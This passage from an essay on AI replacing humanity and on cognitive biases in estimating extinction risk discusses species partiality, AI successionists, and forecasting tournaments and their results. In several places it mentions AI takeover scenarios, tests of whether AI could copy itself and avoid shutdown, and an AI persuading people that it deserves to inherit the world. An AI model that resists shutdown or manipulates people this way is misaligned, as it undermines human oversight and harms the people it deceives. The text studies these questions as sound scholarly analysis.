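Others reject Barnett's fourth premise, that we should count human and AI lives alike. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans have moral value, but she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she doesn't think this makes her irrational.

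She would accept our descendants becoming, over a very long time, as different from us as we are from our ape ancestors, if each generation endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The world may end up better, but the chimpanzees had every reason to object.

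A natural reply is that evolution also gave us the urge to hurt our rivals, which most of us try to suppress, so being innate doesn't justify a preference. But Panickssery can point out that when people reflect on their love for their families and on their cruelty, they usually endorse only the love.

Two different claims are both called species partiality. The first is that humanity has a special value that any observer, human or not, should recognise. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against theorists who give humanity's existence this kind of value on top of the welfare of future lives. The second is that *we* have reason to favour humans because we are human, just as you have reason to favour your own children although they are no more valuable than your neighbour's. Panickssery needs only the second claim, and she can accept its implication that AIs would have equally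 good reason to favour AIs.

This kind of loyalty is a value rather than an error, so Barnett's charge of bias doesn't apply to someone who admits to it. But loyalty may not be enough to support the argument he was attacking. That argument depends on the future being so valuable that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost any delay, and that value comes from the vast number of people who might live over millions of years. Loyalty to family tends to weaken with distance. A woman who loves her grandchildren may feel little for trillions of strangers in other galaxies, even if they are human. Her loyalty gives her a strong reason to prevent an AI takeover in her children's lifetimes, but a much weaker reason to care whether humans or AIs settle those galaxies.

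People may not need to be partial to their own species to oppose being killed. A man who fights off a murderer doesn't have to believe that his life is worth more than the murderer's. Eight billion people have the same right to defend themselves against AIs, however happy the AIs would be afterwards. This is a good reason to prevent a takeover, but it doesn't establish whether the future would be worse without us.

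### Who counts as "us"

Someone who favors their own kind has to say who belongs to it. Ord, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, explained that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If responding to moral reasons is what matters, an AI that did so would also belong to our kind.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli connects the question to an old dispute about what a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism, so no AI could be one of us, and a world inhabited only by AIs would be one in which we had died out. Supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is something more like a mind. They point to the intuition that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would go too. On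 their view, an artificial system with the right kind of mind might count as one of us.

Sauchelli says that writers on existential risk need a conception of "us" that is broad enough to include our distant descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs. Defining "us" by biology alone is awkward because, as Greaves argued, our descendants could evolve into a new species without any loss. If those descendants count as "us" because they share our culture and have a similar kind of mind, we would need a further reason to exclude an AI that does too.

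Ancestry could be a reason to favor human descendants over AI, since they would be our children's children. But by that standard, a cruel descendant would count as one of us and a kind AI would not. Someone who only wants her lineage to continue can accept that. Someone who wants the future to contain certain good things has to consider what the successors are like, and their ancestry is at best evidence of that.

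### People who would welcome replacement

For most of this debate's history, people who wanted humanity to end had reasons that didn't involve AI. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, distinguishes pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no more creatures like us, from a third group who want "posthuman" beings, possibly intelligent machines, to take our place. The first two groups see our absence as an improvement in itself. The third group's position depends on the successors being better than we are, so it is the only one that evidence about AI should affect.

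The third group is itself divided. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, reserves the term "AI successionists" for people who want autonomous AIs, built from scratch, to displace us. Others want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres gives OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an example of this second kind, because he has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading.

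Torres also distinguishes those who think ordinary humans should live alongside posthumans (the coexistence view) from those who think posthumans should replace them (the replacement view). Torres thinks coexistence would lead to replacement in practice, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. This is a real danger, but not an inevitable one. People spend money protecting pandas, which are of little practical use to them, but they have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to. The outcome would therefore depend largely on what the posthumans cared about.

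The journalist Sigal Samuel described a gathering of the third group in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but Samuel could name only the keynote speakers.

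Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could carry it further than we can and have far better experiences than ours, we should let it. His argument is much like Barnett's, except that Faggella treats consciousness as essential. If the AIs turned out not to be conscious, replacing us would destroy what he wants to preserve, so by his own reasoning we should be very cautious until we can tell whether they are.

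A researcher there from a major AI company was less demanding, and told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This argument is much weaker, since libraries also contain a great deal of human writing and few people would consider them a replacement for humans.

Samuel replies to the successionists that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to themselves. That explains why we may care about our own survival. But if the AIs were conscious, their lives would also have value to someone, so her point doesn't show that a future without us would have no value.

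One symposium can't show how common these opinions are. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently and saw no alternative. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, but found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports that Teslo estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just denied that he or his company supports it, but Williams doesn't believe him.

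Handing over control to AI is different from dying out. Teslo's acquaintance did not prefer AI control, but he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. If the AI really was benevolent and human lives went well, its permanent rule might not destroy most of the future's value. It could still be an existential catastrophe for someone who thinks that governing ourselves is a large part of what makes our future worth having. A poll that counted both Teslo's acquaintance and Faggella as supporters of "replacement" would combine two very different judgements.

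Remarks on social media are even harder to interpret. Samuel reports that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers concluded that Musk now wanted AI to replace us, but he may have meant only that spreading superintelligence would be some consolation if it did.

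### The comforts of being replaced

People who accuse others of speciesism explain a belief by its psychological cause. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit gives the same kind of explanation for the belief that we should welcome AI successors. He treats ideas as competing to spread, and argues that this one spreads because it relieves distress, whether or not it is true.

He describes several sources of distress. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they work to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine machines outdoing us at everything we are proud of, and frightening to imagine a future without value. People also want to be on the winning side. Most have learned from experience that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that it could kill them.

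Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir makes all of this easier to bear. Engineers can see their work as helping with the next great step in evolution, people can be proud of being surpassed, as parents are of a gifted child, and the future seems to be in good hands. Kulveit notes that people more commonly relieve the distress in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

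The account is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with examples rather than measurements. It predicts that the pressure is strongest among people who work closest to advanced AI, which fits Teslo's estimate that support for a handover is highest inside the companies. But people who already like the idea of AI successors may be more likely to apply for jobs there. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by asking employees for their views when they join and again a few years later.

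A commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that someone could write much the same about AI safety. People who believe the world is in danger, and that they are among the few who can save it, also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom. A belief can be true whether it is comforting or frightening, so neither account shows who is right about AI successors.

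Kulveit also argues directly against replacement. He thinks its supporters slide from the modest claim that some kind of succession might be desirable one day to the much bolder claim that the kind we will get if nobody prevents it would be good. He adds that humanity is far less wise than it could become, and should improve itself before deciding for everyone who might live later. He also warns that an AI could make no progress in ethics and still become very good at persuading us that it deserves to inherit the world. If so, we should not put much trust in our growing enthusiasm for a successor, particularly if we have been discussing the question with an AI.

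### Swapping the species

Researchers can look for bias more directly by changing only the feature that is supposed to be irrelevant and seeing whether people's verdicts change, rather than by guessing at their motives.

In Barnett's version of this test, we take the claim that an AI future would be worse by the standard of human values, replace "human values" with "North American values", and see whether it still sounds reasonable. The test works well against the objection that AIs would have unfamiliar customs or tastes, but less well against the worry that they would feel nothing, since a universe without joy or love would be a loss by the values of nearly every human culture.

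We can test how much a judgment about replacement by AI depends on species by imagining people in place of the AIs. Suppose one small country kills everyone else on Earth, and its descendants build a civilisation exactly as good as the one we would otherwise have had. This would be the worst crime in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe on the value-based definition, because most of the future's value would survive. Now suppose conscious AIs kill the same number of people and build an equally good civilisation. Someone who calls only the second case an existential catastrophe can't be basing that judgment on the killing. If she really accepts that the two futures are equally good, the remaining difference is that the survivors are human in one case and not in the other.

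In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Their main example was human intelligence. If people think raising it would be bad, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is about right. They may have a good explanation, such as that any change would be risky, but if they can't find one, we have reason to suspect a bias.

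The reversed case of replacement might begin with conscious AIs who have run a flourishing civilisation for ten thousand years. They raise a few humans from frozen embryos, and the humans work out how to destroy the AIs and build an equally good civilisation. Someone who condemns an AI takeover but approves of the human one is favouring her species. If she condemns both, she may be objecting to the killing or to the overthrow of a society that was doing well. The test also applies to successionists, because a person who accepts our replacement by AIs but is appalled by the reverse needs to explain what makes the AIs' lives more valuable when the two civilisations are equally good.

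The weakness of all these tests is that participants may not believe the example's assumptions. Someone asked to assume that the AIs are conscious and happy may still picture machines that feel nothing. Her answer would then look like prejudice but reflect reasonable doubt about AI consciousness. A researcher could ask participants afterwards how good they thought each future would be, and compare verdicts only among those who rated the two futures equally.

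Another swap is relevant to Kulveit's theory. An engineer might be at peace with her company's AI inheriting the world, but find it intolerable for an AI built by a rival company or a hostile government to do so. If the two systems would be equally conscious and equally happy, her reasons for welcoming one apply to the other. She may have grounds to expect a worse future from the rival's AI, for instance because its makers care less about safety. If she has no such grounds, her calm about her own company's AI probably comes partly from having helped to build it.

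## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

People who agree about how bad an AI takeover would be can still disagree about how likely it is. A weather forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to check if it did. People therefore base their estimates on other things, such as disasters they remember, numbers they have recently heard and stories about how the world might end.

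### Disasters that come to mind

More English words have R as their third letter than start with R. Most people think the opposite, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". They are using what psychologists call the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works because common things tend to be easy to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

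News coverage can distort people's estimates of how common different dangers are. In the 1978 study on accidents and disease that Yudkowsky cites, people thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. In general, they overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. A year later, Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the papers' selective coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused these errors, since murders may interest editors and readers for the same reasons.

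People who live on flood plains make the opposite mistake. Many refuse to buy flood insurance even when subsidies bring its price far below its value. Some may expect the government to rescue them, but judging the risk by the worst flood they remember probably also contributes. Dams and levees can make the problem worse by stopping the frequent small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare flood that gets through does enough damage to raise average yearly losses.

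Nobody alive has experienced anything close to human extinction. The closest example may be the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 75,000 years ago, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, but no written record or memory of it survives. If people had only real events to draw on, availability would make them underestimate the risk. However, they have also seen the world end in films, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they showed real events. Such films could raise people's estimates of the chance of a robot war without making them more alert to a gradual loss of control, which is less dramatic.

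### Anchors, hindsight and overconfidence

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Paying people for accurate answers didn't reduce the effect, which psychologists call anchoring.

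An anchor can make an estimate of extinction risk too high or too low, because the estimate shifts towards it. Someone who has just heard a famous scientist give a 50% chance of disaster will probably name a higher figure than someone who has just read the odds of winning a lottery. But the scientist's figure is also evidence, unlike a random number, so moving towards it may be reasonable.

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people to judge whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge, which could cause a flood if it became blocked. The city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions, but 57% of those who also knew that there had been a flood called the city negligent.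 Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference.

People looking back on threats to humanity's existence always know that humanity survived. Hindsight should therefore make the Cold War look safer than it was and lower their estimates of future risk. It also makes smaller disasters look easy to foresee, so people may trust themselves to notice the next big one in time. There were warning signs about the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but Yudkowsky points out that to prevent the explosion, NASA would have had to attend to every warning that looked equally serious.

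Overconfidence makes people too sure of whatever they already believe. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, participants answered general-knowledge questions by giving ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers. About 20 of the 1,000 right answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Anchoring may be partly responsible, because people who start from a best guess tend not to move far enough from it when they set the limits. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, asked its experts for a best guess before asking for the limits.

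Overconfidence pushes very low estimates too low and very high ones too high. Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases averages one in a thousand, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand times the figure she calculated. Similarly, suppose someone has a detailed argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, she can't put the risk much above 80% unless she would expect a disaster even without it.

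### Reading about a rare risk and living with one

People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read about its probability and too little when they learn about it from experience. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, some participants chose between gambles after reading the odds, while others learned about the gambles by pressing buttons, with each press showing one outcome. The first group chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and the second group chose as if they were less likely.

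Small samples explain much of the difference. If a gamble loses 5% of the time and you try it 15 times, you have a 46% chance of never seeing a loss, and you might reasonably conclude that it is safe. A written description mentions the loss however rare it is, which may be enough to make people dwell on it.

Nobody has experienced extinction, so a person who relies on experience will behave as if the risk were zero. People who worry about extinction know it only from descriptions, and a vivid description may lead them to give a 0.1% risk as much weight as a 5% risk. Concern based on descriptions could also be unstable. A reader alarmed by a book about engineered pandemics might gradually stop worrying after a few months without one, even though this is very weak evidence about a rare event.

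### What we can learn from having survived

Nobody could have observed a history that included human extinction, so a long history without it is less reassuring than it seems. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record is misleading because it leaves out the disasters that would have prevented us from existing.

Suppose 1,000 planets like the early Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption over a million years, and intelligent life has only a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and observers remain on 50 of them. Observers also remain on the 500 planets that have no eruption. Observers who examine the rocks will therefore find signs of an eruption on only 50 of 550 planets, or 9%. Anyone who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

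If P is the probability of the disaster and Q is the probability of surviving it, the share of observers who find a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This understates P more when the disaster is less survivable. When Q is zero, no observer finds an eruption, however common eruptions are. When Q is 90% and the true probability is 50%, 47% of observers find one, so the effect almost disappears. The problem therefore hardly affects what we can learn from the Cold War if most nuclear wars would have left plenty of survivors.

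Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument mainly to natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Some evidence avoids this problem. Astronomers can use telescopes to count asteroids that might still hit us, and a crater on the Moon records an impact that didn't threaten our ancestors, although in 2010 scientists could not yet precisely date large numbers of lunar craters.

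Even a disaster that did happen can give a misleading picture of the risk. An earlier paper by Ćirković, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), considers the asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. Only a fairly small range of impacts at that time could have led to modern humans, so the size of this one may be a poor guide to what usually hits planets like ours.

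The main objection to the anthropic shadow is that survival is evidence of safety. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* explains a similar objection with two guns, one of which fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other only once. You pick one at random, point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. If you have to play again, you should keep the same gun, because it is almost certainly the safer one. A player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a one in 1,000 chance, because she is sure to use the dangerous gun once.

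The same reasoning applies to planets. In the first example, every planet had the same known risk, but real observers are trying to find out how dangerous their planet is. A commenter on Rose's (2024) post about Thomas's paper gives roughly this example. Suppose 500 planets have a 50% risk of an eruption in each period, another 500 have a 10% risk, and every eruption kills everyone on the planet. After one period, observers remain on 250 of the dangerous planets and 450 of the safer ones. A survivor should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that she lives on a dangerous planet from 50% to 36%, and her estimate of the risk in the next period from 30% to 24%.

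Someone who concluded that the risk of an eruption was zero because her planet had never had one would be far too optimistic. Someone who concluded after a week without rain that it never rains would make the same mistake, even though rain has nothing to do with whether observers exist. Both people should start with an estimate based on whatever else they know and lower it as the quiet period gets longer.

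Crisford shows why this works even for disasters that people sometimes survive. If Q is the chance of surviving one disaster, the probability of having k disasters in your past and still being here is the probability of k disasters multiplied by Q^k. Q^k is the same whether disasters are common or rare, so it makes no difference when you compare possible rates. This means the bias in survivors' records and the evidence from their survival cancel out.

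Crisford could recover the anthropic shadow effect only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from only those observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. Nobody seems to have given a good reason for choosing that group. Crisford also notes that Bostrom, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, had rejected other arguments because they depended so heavily on which group was chosen.

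The objection is convincing, but a record without a catastrophe can still be weak evidence of low risk if it is short. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. We have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. Even if the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe were 1%, we would have a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. We have no record at all for AI capable of taking over the world.

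### Percentages and odds

People have so little evidence about such events that their answers can depend heavily on how a researcher asks the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, asked 912 American college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Coleman and colleagues also found a median of 5% for extinction among the Americans they surveyed.

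The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

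No new evidence about extinction could explain a change that large. The examples probably acted as anchors, but the percentage question may also have anchored answers, because people are used to seeing percentages between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write "1%" in one format and "1 in a million" in the other, and mean much the same by both.

The comparison changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. People discussing *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the research, suggested testing two more groups. One would get the same unlikely examples as percentages, and the other would get odds with more likely examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If the estimates stayed low in the first group and rose in the second, the examples would be responsible.

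Neither answer looks trustworthy, and 1 in 15 million is probably too low. If asteroid impacts like the one about 65 million years ago happen roughly once in that length of time, the chance of another before 2100 is about 1 in 830,000. Even if only a tenth of such impacts would kill everyone, the risk from asteroids alone would exceed the median respondent's estimate for all causes combined. Astronomers have looked for large asteroids on a collision course and found none, which could justify a lower estimate for asteroids but would not explain why war, disease and AI add almost nothing.

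### The forecasting tournament

Forecasters usually improve by finding out how wrong they were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and there are few good short-term signs of long-run outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, and published the results in July 2023.

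The tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100, and explained their reasoning. They worked in teams and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The organisers hoped combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

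| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

*Median estimates from the tournament and the surveys that accompanied it.*

After four months of discussion, neither group had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had carefully updated on evidence, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. A wrong forecast for next year will soon embarrass the forecaster, but participants are unlikely to face much embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. In support of this explanation, the researchers report that people very worried about AI made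 especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

That fits the explanation, but it could also happen without bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2050 should make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested another reason the participants didn't reach agreement. Many had barely encountered arguments about AI and extinction before, and a few months of discussion, with dozens of other questions to answer, may not have been long enough to absorb them.

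By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the questions were known. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

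These four results are a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the pace of AI, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed them all. They are also weak evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous. Forecasters did not underestimate every technology, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. For 2024, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts, while the true figure was 0.01 million.

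Individual participants did no better than two simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a rule that predicts no change would also predict no extinction every year, and would be correct until the year extinction happened.

So far, short-run accuracy hasn't shown whose long-run forecasts to believe, although the institute had hoped it would. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

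### Why people disagree about AI

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project on AI alone to find out why the two sides had failed to agree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to work together over eight weeks in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

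The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship that left most people alive and working would not count, so the answers don't measure how likely participants thought such a dictatorship was.

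The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Different expectations about the next few years weren't the main cause either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning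 the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, giving this a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that threatened humanity, or that even a very advanced AI could easily kill everyone.

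The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy. This question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, much of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about when it would cause harm.

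The sceptics started their estimates from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, and the evidence doesn't show which one applies to AI. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

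A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suspected that the worried group was biased, because people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by changing a 0.1% estimate to 2%. The suspicion is reasonable, but superforecasters may also be biased, because they earned their reputations on questions where predicting no dramatic change is usually correct. Both groups also said that it would strongly influence them if their peers changed their minds, which could be sensible deference to people they trust or simple conformity.

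The study had only 22 participants, too few to separate these explanations. The worried participants also came from a narrow circle, because staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended them. But the failure to agree wasn't especially unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, only about 34% of answers described a change of belief, while 24% described no change and 41% described the outcome as complicated.

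### What better methods can fix

Asking people to write down a number at least reveals what they are assuming. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people at congressional hearings on AI rely on forecasts without stating them. A written forecast also protects against hindsight bias, because people can't later claim they expected whatever happened.

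Combining forecasts reduces random error. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. When nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, the median forecast does too, and if a question's format pulls everyone towards 5%, averaging their answers makes 5% look better supported than it is.

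Researchers can look for this kind of error by asking the same question in several formats. If the answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong, though the conflict doesn't show which. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could make an enormous difference, because the public's answers changed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

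This matters more for policy than the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. If an AI catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the worried group's estimate of 20% would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths, the sceptics' 0.12% would mean nearly ten million, and 1 in 30 million would mean about 270. Either of the first two estimates would justify a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe, and several sceptics said they considered their own estimates worryingly high.

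## Combining several risks and dividing effort among them

An estimate of extinction risk usually combines several smaller estimates. AI might kill everyone only if a series of things all happen, and AI is only one of the ways humanity could end. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a sequence will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many separate dangers will.

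Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is 0.8^5, or 33%. Now suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of disaster is 9.6%. Someone whose overall estimates stay close to 80% for the sequence and 1% for the ten routes will worry far too much about the first and far too little about the second.

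Maya Bar-Hillel found both mistakes in a 1973 experiment with coloured marbles, where most people chose the bet they were less likely to win. They preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). But they preferred the half-red bag to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%).

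### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and thought the students were judging how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

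The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

A plausible causal link, like a good fit, can make two things together seem more likely than one of them alone. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 and the man with the heart attack were different people, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The same bias could affect how people judge stories about AI takeover, in which each event usually causes the next.

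Professional forecasters made the mistake too. At a 1982 conference, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this result to warn readers about futurists who attach many details to their predictions.

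Some of these errors are easier to prevent than others. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake about Linda. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments reduced the error and that it became much rarer when people could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people on the Linda problem and a similar one about a man called James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* reports that they found the effect for Linda but probably not for James.

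People also make this error outside personality sketches. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than their estimate for the least likely of the three.

### Dangers left off the list

The forecasters' answers are inconsistent, but they don't show which estimate was wrong. Perhaps 0.47% was too high because the invasion made a good story. Or perhaps 0.14% was too low because the forecasters who gave it hadn't thought of an invasion, while the others had been reminded of one.

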